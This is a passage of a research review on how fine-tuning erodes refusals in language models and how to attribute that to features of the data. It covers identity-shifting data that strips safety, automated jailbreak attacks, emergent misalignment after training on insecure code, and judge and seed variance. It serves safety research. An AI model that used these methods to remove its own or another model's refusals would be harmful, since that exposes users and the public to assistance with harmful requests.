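# Which properties of fine-tuning data cause safety regressions, and how researchers can tell

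## Lost refusals after fine-tuning, and why dataset features are hard to separate

A large language model goes through several rounds of training before public release. Pretraining on a huge body of text teaches it to continue a passage. Later rounds train it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some of them. Developers call this last part safety alignment. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) expect an aligned model to comply with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A refusal is usually a short reply such as "I can't help with that", sometimes with a reason.

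Many companies and hobbyists then train the model once more on data of their own, perhaps to make it better at customer support or at writing code. This is fine-tuning: further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. In the supervised kind, each training example pairs a prompt with the response the user would like to see. Write *sᵢ* for the standing instructions that open example *i* (the system prompt), *uᵢ* for the user's message and *aᵢ* for the desired answer. Fine-tuning starts from the model's weights *θ* and looks for the change *Δθ* that minimises

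Σᵢ −log p(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *uᵢ*; *θ* + *Δθ*)

Fine-tuning on this objective makes the answers in the dataset more probable. No term in the sum rewards the model for refusing requests it used to refuse, so the model keeps those refusals only if the new updates happen not to change them.

Models often stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, even on harmless data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it refused. They then fine-tuned it separately on two datasets unrelated to bank robbery. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the model began its reply with a numbered plan for the robbery. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it still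 refused.

Researchers measure such losses by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage that it answers harmfully. The term is used even when the fine-tuning data is benign and nobody is attacking the model. The ASR depends a good deal on the judge that decides which answers are harmful, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, scored the same fine-tuned models in two ways. A keyword check, which counts every reply that lacks a refusal phrase, gave an ASR of 95.8%. A language model that checked each reply for real help with the request gave 66.5%.

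### The 2023 finding and its later history

Research on this subject began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5, so it works as an attack success rate (ASR) with a strict judge.

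They tried three tiers of data. The explicitly harmful tier contained up to 100 harmful instructions with compliant answers. The "identity-shifting" tier contained only 10 examples, in which the model takes on the persona of an obedient assistant. These had no toxic content, and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of them. The benign tier consisted of Alpaca and Dolly, a similar general-purpose collection from Databricks.

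| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 explicitly harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The results in the two benign rows were surprising. The figures are much smaller than those in the rows above, but they show what happens when a well-meaning customer uploads ordinary data. Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations without testing which was right: the model may forget its earlier alignment as it learns something new, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

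The gap between the tiers cannot be attributed to harmful content alone, because the number of examples, the system prompt and the number of passes through the data also differ from row to row. For Llama-2, the learning rate and batch size differ too. In a separate test on Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety with the same data. Any claim about a dataset therefore depends on the training procedure, and comparisons between datasets need to keep that procedure fixed.

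The effect persists three years and several model generations later. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five ordinary datasets. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. In three LoRA runs per dataset on each of seven models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and the programming dataset Code-Alpaca in 15. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. After LoRA training on the same examples, the ASR was only 2.4%, so the effect of the data also depends on the training method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From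 Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, report that training on Dolly similarly weakened refusals in the newer Qwen3-8B.

Fine-tuning on maths data does not always leave refusals intact. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, GSM8K and the medical exam questions of MedQA mostly preserved refusals, but GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Alssum and colleagues found that GSM8K raised the attack success rate in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and He and colleagues found that random samples of maths data did more harm than random samples of general instructions. Differences in models and training settings may account for some of the disagreement. The effect of maths is also hard to isolate, because it is only one of many things that set GSM8K apart from Alpaca. GSM8K's answers are worked calculations that end in a number, they all have much the same tone,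 and every prompt is the same sort of request.

### Features that travel together

Two invented training examples show why dataset features are hard to separate. In the first, someone asks how to stop overspending on food. The answer is a chatty numbered list of about 180 words that opens with "Great question!" and says that only an idiot goes shopping hungry. In the second, someone asks about notice under a lease, and the answer is one sentence: "The tenant shall give written notice no later than thirty days before the term ends."

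| Feature of the answer | Food example | Lease example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 180 words | 15 words |
| Topic | household budgeting | tenancy law |
| Format | numbered list | single sentence |
| Register | chatty | formal |
| Toxicity score | slightly raised by "idiot" | near zero |

Neither example is harmful. Suppose a team fine-tunes one copy of a model on 5,000 examples like the first and another copy on 5,000 like the second, and the two copies end up with ASRs of 30% and 5%. Any row of the table could explain the difference, and so could features the table leaves out, such as the eager opening line. Collecting another 10,000 examples of each kind would not help separate these explanations, because every new food example would have the same combination of features.

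Real datasets show much the same pattern. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets, two of them openly harmful. The two harmful datasets did by far the most damage. They also had the least varied vocabulary and the longest answers, with means of 123 and 374 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against 45 to 65 for Alpaca, an engineering set and a legal set. Ranking these five datasets by answer length gives the exact reverse of ranking them by variety of vocabulary. This is partly because the measure of variety divides the number of different words by the total number, and longer texts repeat more words. Harmful content, length and repetitiveness all rise together, so we can't tell from these five datasets how much of the damage comes from each.

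### Four terms from causal inference

Statisticians have names for the ways in which such comparisons fail, and the names are worth keeping apart.

A *confounder* is a factor that affects both the feature under study and the outcome, and so distorts the association between them. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) gives the example of testing whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. An email's topic may influence both how politely people write and how fast others answer, so the test has to account for topic. In the lease example, legal questions might attract short answers and also, for reasons unrelated to length, have little effect on refusals. Short answers would then look protective even if their length had no effect.

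*Collinearity* means that two features move together so closely that the data cannot separate their effects. A little algebra shows why. Suppose that the true relation is

ASR = *a* + *b*·length + *c*·variety

and that in the available datasets variety always equals *d* − *k*·length. Substituting gives

ASR = (*a* + *cd*) + (*b* − *ck*)·length

The data can determine *b* − *ck* but not *b* or *c* separately. An analyst could attribute the whole effect to length or to variety, and the fit would be equally good. When the features are almost collinear, a regression still produces separate coefficients, but they are unstable, and adding one dataset can flip their signs.

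*Overlap* means that every level of one feature occurs with every level of the others. If *A* = 1 stands for a long answer and *Z* for all the other features, overlap requires 0 < P(*A* = 1 | *Z*) < 1 for every value of *Z* that matters. The invented datasets break this condition because they contain no long answers about tenancy law and no short ones about food. Any prediction a model makes for a long answer about tenancy law is therefore an extrapolation.

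Overlap is harder to get with text than with most kinds of data. An email's text determines whether it is polite, so if an analyst adjusts for the whole text to guard against confounding, the probability of politeness is exactly 0 or 1, and there are no comparable polite and impolite emails left. Gui and Veitch instead adjust for a learned summary of the text that keeps what matters for the outcome and drops what only reveals the tone. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes the same problem more generally, explaining that richer text accounts for more of the confounding but weakens overlap because it has many dimensions.

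A *mediator* is a factor that lies on the path from cause to outcome. Suppose that numbered lists make answers longer, and that the extra length weakens refusals. Length then mediates the effect of format. An analyst who controls for length will find that format has no effect, even though switching from lists to single sentences would have protected the model. The same feature can be a confounder for one question and a mediator for another, and the analyst can't tell which from the data alone. Pandey and colleagues draw such a path from a dataset feature, through drift in the model's internal states, to the ASR, but the arrows in their diagram are assumptions of the analysis.

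### What counts as one observation

ASR is measured on a finished model, so each training run provides only one observation about the effect of a dataset feature. The hypothetical comparison above involved 10,000 training examples and perhaps 500 test requests, but it contains two observations, one for each model. More test requests would measure those two models more precisely but wouldn't show what another pair trained in the same way would do.

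A number called the random seed controls the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset. In the worst case, changing only the seed moved the harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82. Randomness from before fine-tuning also matters. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse. They attribute 49% of the variation to the choice of pretraining data, with wide error bars, and the rest to differences between runs on the same data. To account for this kind of randomness, *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of repeated trainings of one older language model, includes a statistical method that treats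 both the seeds and the test items as sources of uncertainty. Cao and colleagues likewise treat each fine-tuned model as one case.

Repeating fine-tuning with different seeds shows how consistent each dataset's ASR is, but researchers can't tell from this which feature is responsible, because all runs on a dataset share the same features. Six datasets with five seeds each give 30 models but still only six values of average answer length. To identify the responsible feature, researchers need more datasets, or versions of one dataset that differ in a single respect.

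### Prediction, contribution and prevention

Studies in this field tend to ask "what in the data causes the damage?" and then answer one of three narrower questions.

To guess how risky a new dataset is, a researcher needs to know which features predict a regression. Correlations across many datasets and runs can show this, and confounding doesn't necessarily prevent it. If long answers go with high ASR in the datasets that people actually use, length is a useful warning sign even if it does no harm itself. It stops working once somebody acts on it, for example by shortening every answer, or once new datasets arrive in which length no longer occurs with the same other features. Statistical adjustment tries to identify causes from these correlations, but it needs the right confounders and enough overlap.

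The question of which examples contributed to a regression concerns one particular dataset and one training procedure. He and colleagues addressed it by ranking benign examples according to how closely the parameter update from each one resembles the update from known harmful examples. Influence functions and datamodels also address it, by estimating how the trained model would differ if the training data had been slightly different. Researchers need to check these scores by retraining, and surface features can distort them. Wang and colleagues note that raw gradient scores favour examples with short answers, whether or not those examples do more damage. Even with a correct list of the contributing examples, researchers would still have to work out what those examples have in common.

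To find out which change to the data would have prevented a regression, researchers have to change the data, train again and compare the results. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that the model itself had written, and fine-tuning on these did far less harm. This is good evidence that the answers matter, but it does not show which feature of them is responsible, because wording, length, format and familiarity all changed together. A controlled ablation can narrow this down by changing one feature and holding the others as fixed as possible. A change to the data can also reduce the harm without removing its cause. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, even though every original Alpaca example was still there.

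The work of Guo and colleagues shows most clearly that identifying the examples that contribute to safety regressions is different from preventing those regressions. They ranked Alpaca examples by gradient similarity to harmful data, using the approach of He and colleagues, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that ranked lowest. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so the damage doesn't come only from a few bad examples. The ranking does help identify more harmful examples, but avoiding them is far from sufficient to prevent the damage, at least in this setting. One plausible explanation is redundancy, meaning that almost any 100 examples can cause the damage, so removing the worst ones leaves others that still do.

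In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) connect the two questions more successfully. They scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public training set, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses, then removed the top fifth and trained again. Across three model families, removing these examples cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%. It is still unclear which features of the examples matter. They included failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and direct coding tasks, but the researchers noticed these patterns only when they looked through the removed data afterwards.

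## How much of a measured change comes from the training run or the test

The Alpaca test in which Qi and colleagues varied the training settings shows how far the ASR can move while the data stay the same. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass under eight combinations of learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, and batch size, the number of examples that go into one update. Afterwards the harmfulness rate was:

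| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. The rate differed by about 31 points between the mildest and harshest settings, but the same model's results on Alpaca and Dolly differed by only 4 points.

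### Training settings as a rival cause

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage that other researchers attribute to benign data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly with common default settings and tested it on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The ASR was 15.96%. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and the number of batches processed before each update. The best combination reduced the ASR to 4.62%, and the model's score on a test of general instruction-following rose slightly. On Alpaca, the same kind of search reduced the ASR from 18.46% to 8.08%. A little of the improvement is probably luck, because these results are the best of many runs.

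On Dolly, the search cut the ASR of a small Qwen model from 63.46% to 13.27% and that of a small Phi model from 49.04% to 18.27%. But the scores of all three models fell by 5 to 9 points on a separate set of harmless requests that look suspicious, so part of the gain may come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights instead of fine-tuning it on data. They found that, at a moderate level of noise, the model's refusals disappeared while its general ability declined only slowly. Among their fine-tuned models, the attack success rate (ASR) also tended to be higher the further the weights had moved from the original. So a dataset may look dangerous because it moves the weights a long way, whatever its content.

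Still, settings can't be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on Orca, a collection of instructions with detailed explanations, and measured an ASR of 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% (one request in 520) with 50,000. If the training procedure alone caused the damage, training on Orca should have caused some too. The settings seem more likely to amplify or dampen an effect that depends on the data.

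Published results don't support a general rule about how the number of passes through the fine-tuning data affects safety. Qi and colleagues found little change in Llama-2's harmfulness after one, three and five passes through Alpaca (16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%). Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained the same model on GSM8K and found that the attack success rate (ASR) generally rose with longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that after the first pass, harmfulness either rose further or stayed at its raised level. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate causes most of the harm early, so further passes make little difference. With a lower learning rate, they report that the ASR fell from 15.56% to 8.56% over longer training.

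Training length also matters for emergent misalignment, a related failure in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as code with security holes. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code. They trained a second copy of each on secure code for the same number of updates, so that any difference between the copies would reflect the content of the code rather than the training itself. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by update 8 of 40 with no significant misalignment, but its alignment then declined sharply. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default reduced the gap between the insecure and secure copies from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale.

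Stopping early did not work for every dataset, though. When Schreiber and Goldstein used the same training procedure with reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average before they were 40% of the way through learning the task. No stopping point both avoided misalignment and kept 90% of the task performance.

How well a remedy works also depends on the training settings. *AsFT* (2025) compared ways of preserving safety and found that two defences that work through the training data kept harmful scores low only within a narrow range of learning rates. A dataset edit that seems to prevent a regression at one learning rate may therefore fail at another.

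### The prompt template

A prompt template is the fixed text a developer wraps around each user's message. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K with five templates and tested every model with all five, using three random seeds for each. The table gives the ASR for three of these templates: a plain one, the one commonly used with Alpaca, and one that opens with an instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe. The test was DirectHarm4, a list of 400 direct requests that the researchers drew from four categories where fine-tuned models often fail.

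| Template in training | Tested with plain template | Tested with Alpaca template | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

All the models were fine-tuned on the same maths problems, yet their ASR afterwards ranged from 1% to 46%. For each test template, ASR was highest in the model trained with that same template. This was true even with the safety prompt. A model trained and tested with it had an ASR of 18.08%, while a model trained without it and tested with it had an ASR of 1.08%, though maths accuracy fell from 33.5% to 30.0%.

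Matching templates can distort comparisons between datasets, because public datasets often come with a customary template. If researchers train on each dataset in its own template but test every model in Alpaca's, the Alpaca dataset will look worse for safety than it should. Part of the apparent effect of format or style would then come from the match between training and test templates.

The choice of test requests can change the result just as much. The model that Lyu and colleagues trained and tested with the plain template had an ASR of 0.26% on AdvBench and 11.00% on DirectHarm4. They also fine-tuned a model on OpenOrca, which is closely related to the Orca dataset that appeared safe in Kim and colleagues' experiments. With the plain template, its ASR was 2.12% on AdvBench and 36.25% on DirectHarm4. This was a single run, and the two groups used different settings, but the result casts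 some doubt on whether Orca is safe. AdvBench may be too easy a test to detect the damage.

### Giving every dataset the same amount of training

Fraser and colleagues point out that training on a larger dataset involves more updates if the batch size and number of passes are fixed. In experiments by He and colleagues, five passes through subsets of 100 examples in batches of 20 took 25 updates, while one pass through the whole of Alpaca in batches of 128 took about 400. The attack success rate was 13.0% after training on random subsets and 34.6% after training on the full dataset. This difference does not show that more data is more harmful, because the number of updates rose sixteenfold and the batch size also changed.

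Pandey and colleagues faced a more extreme version of this problem, with datasets ranging from 476 to 52,002 examples. To keep the level of training comparable, they stopped each run when the training loss reached 1.3. This loss is the −log p that fine-tuning minimises, averaged over the answer tokens. At a loss of 1.3, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 27% on average (geometric mean).

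Stopping every run at the same loss makes the models fit their own datasets about equally well, but the number of updates can differ. In the invented food and lease example, suppose the model already writes much like the food answers, so its loss starts at 1.4 on them and at 2.6 on the lease clauses. If training stops at a loss of 1.3 and the loss falls by 0.1 every 20 updates in both runs, the food run takes 20 updates and the lease run takes 260. The lease model gets 13 times as much training because the wording of its data is less familiar. If it then refuses less often, the cause might be the legal language or the extra 240 updates, and this comparison can't separate the two.

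Results can also depend on when training stops. Pandey and colleagues tested their models every 50 updates with a strong attack that searches for inputs that break refusals. The model trained on legal text had an ASR of 71.25% after 300 updates, tied for the highest of the six models, but 57.50% after 500 updates, the lowest. A researcher who tested only after 300 updates could have reached a very different conclusion about legal text than one who tested only after 500. However, the percentages correspond to 80 test requests, which gives each a standard error of about 5 points, so much of the change may be noise.

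*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) instead fixes the number of updates at 250. It trains the same starting model, with the same LoRA settings, on four versions of one dataset, which rewrite the same source examples in different ways. After a control run on the source examples with their original instructions, the model's harmfulness score was 1.00, compared with 1.01 before fine-tuning, so 250 updates did no measurable damage by themselves. This design is much better for comparing datasets. Its main weakness is that every run used the same seed.

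Two training runs with equal numbers of examples and updates can still use different amounts of text. Fraser and colleagues cut Alpaca down to 14,624 examples to match Dolly. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service, a run on Dolly cost $37.95 and a run on the reduced Alpaca cost $17.42, because Dolly's examples contain more tokens. Since no single way of matching datasets makes everything equal, a sensible check is to compare them at equal numbers of examples and again at equal numbers of updates or tokens, and to be wary of any difference that appears in only one comparison.

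### Variation between runs and between answers

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral AI's, on Dolly and Alpaca, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. This gave them 150 saved models, including those trained on a model's own answers. Each one answered the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and its harmfulness score was the share of requests it fulfilled.

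Some of the variation comes from how a model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one, but at higher temperatures it picks partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Fraser and colleagues tested the same models five times at a temperature of 0.7 and generally found a wider spread of scores in the fine-tuned models than in the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked a user who asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, but wrote the abuse on another attempt. A single answer per request is therefore a rather unreliable measure of safety, particularly for fine-tuned models.

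The random seed used in training adds further variation. The harmfulness scores of 0.73 to 0.82 for Llama models that differed only in seed came from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so the range reflects randomness in both training and sampling. Higher temperature raised the Llama models' average score, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model at each temperature might have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

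The random seed can also change whether a study finds misalignment in a model at all. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds. Two models showed significant misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. With a single seed per model, the study could have counted anywhere from two to five affected models.

### Judges, and what they count as harm

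Noise of this kind averages out over enough runs. A biased judge is a worse problem because its errors can depend on the dataset, and more training runs can then make a wrong result look more certain. For example, the keyword check used by Kim and colleagues includes "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!" among its refusal phrases. If a friendly dataset taught a model to open every reply with "Hello!", the model would get a perfect safety score even if it helped with every harmful request.

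The bias is uneven in real results. For models trained on 100 random Alpaca examples, He and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.7% from keywords and 13.0% from a language model judge. For models trained on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the figures are 95.3% and 65.8%, so the gap grows from about 6 points to about 30. Their language model judge gives lower scores to vague or repetitive replies, so data that makes a model comply with requests but give useless answers will look much worse on the keyword check than on the judge's scores.

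Language model judges also disagree with each other. Schreiber and Goldstein had two of them score the same 100 replies, and agreement was moderate (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When one of these judges scored replies again, 94% of its scores were identical, but that consistency doesn't show that the scores were right.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as harm. For requests that called for hate speech, Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of the replies with Google's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. When a user asked both models for insults to use against a mother-in-law, the Llama model replied with a harmless remark about the economy, which scored 0.040, and the Mistral model supplied insults, which scored 0.899. SORRY-Bench's judge counted both replies as fulfilling the request. The judge counted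 the Llama model's rebuke about the students as a refusal, but the rebuke scored 0.548 for toxicity, perhaps because it repeated the request's hostile language.

Toxicity and non-refusal are different outcomes. After training on Dolly, the Mistral model's replies became more toxic on average, while the Llama model fulfilled more requests with little change in the toxicity of its replies. A dataset feature could plausibly affect one outcome and not the other, so a study that measures only refusals can support claims only about refusals.

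### How many runs a comparison needs

The random Alpaca subsets of He and colleagues make a useful worked example. Over five runs, the mean ASR was 13.0% and the standard deviation was 8.6 points. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether another kind of subset, say one with only short answers, gives a different ASR. If both groups have a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs needed in each group to detect a true difference of δ is about

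n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With σ = 8.6, this gives n ≈ 1,160 / δ².

| True difference in ASR | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 47 |
| 10 points | 12 |
| 15 points | 5 or 6 |
| 20 points | 3 |

With five runs per group, researchers can therefore detect only differences of about 15 points or more. This threshold is slightly too low because the formula uses a normal approximation. An exact calculation for a t-test gives a threshold of about 17 points, and detecting a 10-point difference would take 13 runs per group.

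The standard deviation is also uncertain because it is estimated from only five runs. If the results are roughly normal, its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. Five runs per group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference if the true standard deviation were 5 points, but it would take nearly 100 if it were 25. It would be sensible to do a few more pilot runs before choosing the number of runs per group.

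By this standard, many comparisons between benign datasets are inconclusive. In the experiments of He and colleagues, random subsets of Alpaca gave a higher ASR than random subsets of Dolly (13.0% against 8.2%), but the difference is only about one standard error. With the full datasets the order was reversed (34.6% for Alpaca and 44.8% for Dolly), and the difference is still under two standard errors. These results are not a good basis for calling either dataset more dangerous or for explaining why it would be.

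### Minimum controls

Researchers who want to attribute a safety regression to a feature of the data should at least compare the suspect data with a random subset of the same size from the same source. The random subset shows how much damage ordinary examples do under the same training. Researchers should train on each dataset with several seeds, using a calculation like the one above to choose the number. If they draw a new random subset for each run, the spread in results will also include variation from which examples were drawn.

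The learning rate, batch size, number of updates, templates and temperature should be the same for both groups. Repeating the comparison at a second learning rate is also useful, because a difference that appears only at a high learning rate is much less of a worry for people who train at a low one. These settings are harder to control for in hosted models, where the provider may add safety measures. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca, whereas the open models became more harmful, and they suspect that OpenAI applies its own safety measures during or after training.

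Finally, two judges of different kinds should score the same replies, and a person should read a sample of their disagreements. He et al. compared 100 examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data with 100 random ones, using all four basic controls: an equal-sized random subset, five seeds, fixed settings and two judges. The ASR on Alpaca was 71.0% for their most damaging selection and 13.0% for the random examples, a difference far too large for seed noise to explain.

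## Comparing datasets by their measured features

The simplest way to look for damaging features is to compare whole datasets. Researchers measure features of each dataset, such as its average answer length. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each dataset, measure the ASR of every copy, and look for features that rise or fall with the ASR. Researchers call this screening, because it sorts a long list of candidate features into those worth testing properly and those that probably matter less.

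The screens in this section use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It replaces every value with its rank, so the dataset with the shortest answers gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of datasets and *dᵢ* is the difference between dataset *i*'s rank on the feature and its rank on ASR. A value of 1 means that the two orders match exactly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Because only the order counts, one dataset with enormously long answers can't dominate the result as it could in an ordinary correlation.

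### Six datasets and thirteen features

Pandey, Simko and colleagues screened six datasets this way in *Accidental Misalignment* (2025), which they later expanded into *Accidental Vulnerability*. Alpaca and three specialist sets on electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity were harmless. The other two, LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful, pair harmful requests with compliant answers. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each dataset with the same LoRA settings and stopped each run at the same loss. They then ran three automated attacks (GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ) on 80 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. These attacks search for wording that gets a request past the model's refusals. The researchers scored the replies with HarmBench's own classifier.

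| Fine-tuning data | Average ASR | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 13.8% |
| Engineering | 20.0% | 21.3% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| Alpaca | 20.4% | 21.3% | 23.8% | 16.3% |
| Legal | 21.7% | 22.5% | 23.8% | 18.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 22.5% | 23.8% | 18.8% |
| LAT-Harmful | 42.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| CB-Harmful | 61.7% | 58.8% | 70.0% | 56.3% |

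The harmless datasets did very little damage. Each model faced 240 attempts, made up of 80 requests under each of three attacks. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are 45 successful attempts against the original model, 48 to 52 against the four models trained on harmless data, and 102 and 148 against the two trained on harmful data. The standard error of each average is at least 2.6 percentage points, or about six attempts, so the differences between the harmless datasets could easily be noise.

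When Pandey and colleagues sent 400 harmful requests without an attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 17.0% for the original model and between 17.0% and 17.75% for the four models trained on harmless data. In contrast, Qi and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both found that training on Alpaca clearly weakened refusals. The difference may arise because Pandey and colleagues stopped training early, at a loss of 1.3. If the model could already predict Alpaca's answers fairly well, training to that loss may have barely changed it.

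For each dataset, the researchers averaged 13 features. Ten of them were the length, readability, sentiment, toxicity and variety of vocabulary of the prompts and of the answers, and the other three measured how similar each answer was to its prompt. Six features had a significant correlation with ASR:

| Feature | Published ρ | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.714 | 0.0009 |
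| Prompt toxicity | 0.708 | 0.0010 |
| Answer toxicity | 0.701 | 0.0012 |
| Prompt variety | 0.613 | 0.0068 |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.664 | 0.0027 |
| Answer variety | −0.714 | 0.0009 |

The negative signs mean that ASR was higher for datasets with more repetitive answers and for datasets with gloomier prompts. In the first version of the study, the researchers interpreted both signs the opposite way and suggested that repetitive answers and gloomy prompts may protect the model. They later used the significant features in their mediation analysis.

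### Counting each dataset once

The published p-values are far too small for six datasets. The usual formula for testing a correlation is

*t* = ρ √((*n* − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.714 and *n* = 6, *t* is 2.04 and the p-value is 0.11. With *n* = 18, *t* is 4.08 and the p-value is 0.00087, which matches the published p-value. The analysis therefore seems to have treated each dataset as three observations, one for each attack.

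Like extra seeds, the three attacks provide some more information about each dataset's ASR, but none about other datasets. All three results for CB-Harmful come from one fine-tuned model and one average answer length, 374 tokens. If *r* is the correlation between results that share a dataset, the 18 results are worth about 18 / (1 + 2*r*) independent ones, which is 18 if *r* = 0 but only six if *r* = 1. In this study *r* must be close to 1, because the two harmful datasets had much higher ASRs under every attack. Counting saved checkpoints or base models as extra datasets would cause the same problem. The simplest solution is to average all the results for each dataset before calculating the correlation between ASR and a feature such as answer length.

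The next table does this with the published feature averages and ASRs. Each p-value is the share of the 720 possible orderings of six datasets that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

| Feature | ρ, six datasets | p-value | ρ, four harmless datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer toxicity | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Prompt toxicity | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Answer length | 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
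| Answer variety | −0.70 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The correlations are about as strong as before, but none of the 13 features is significant at the 5% level. Answer toxicity now ranks above answer length. The correlations for prompt variety and prompt sentiment, the other two features that had looked significant, fall to 0.46 and −0.58.

Testing many features weakens the evidence further. A feature unrelated to safety would have a 14% chance of correlating with ASR as strongly as answer length does. Among 13 such features, we would expect about two to correlate that strongly by luck.

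### Length, variety and harmful content

The feature averages show why the screen could not have identified a cause even with smaller p-values.

| Dataset | Answer length (tokens) | Answer variety | Answer toxicity | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 45.5 | 0.882 | 0.0008 | 21.7% |
| Alpaca | 56.4 | 0.848 | 0.0044 | 20.4% |
| Engineering | 65.1 | 0.841 | 0.0007 | 20.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 105 | 0.757 | 0.0009 | 21.7% |
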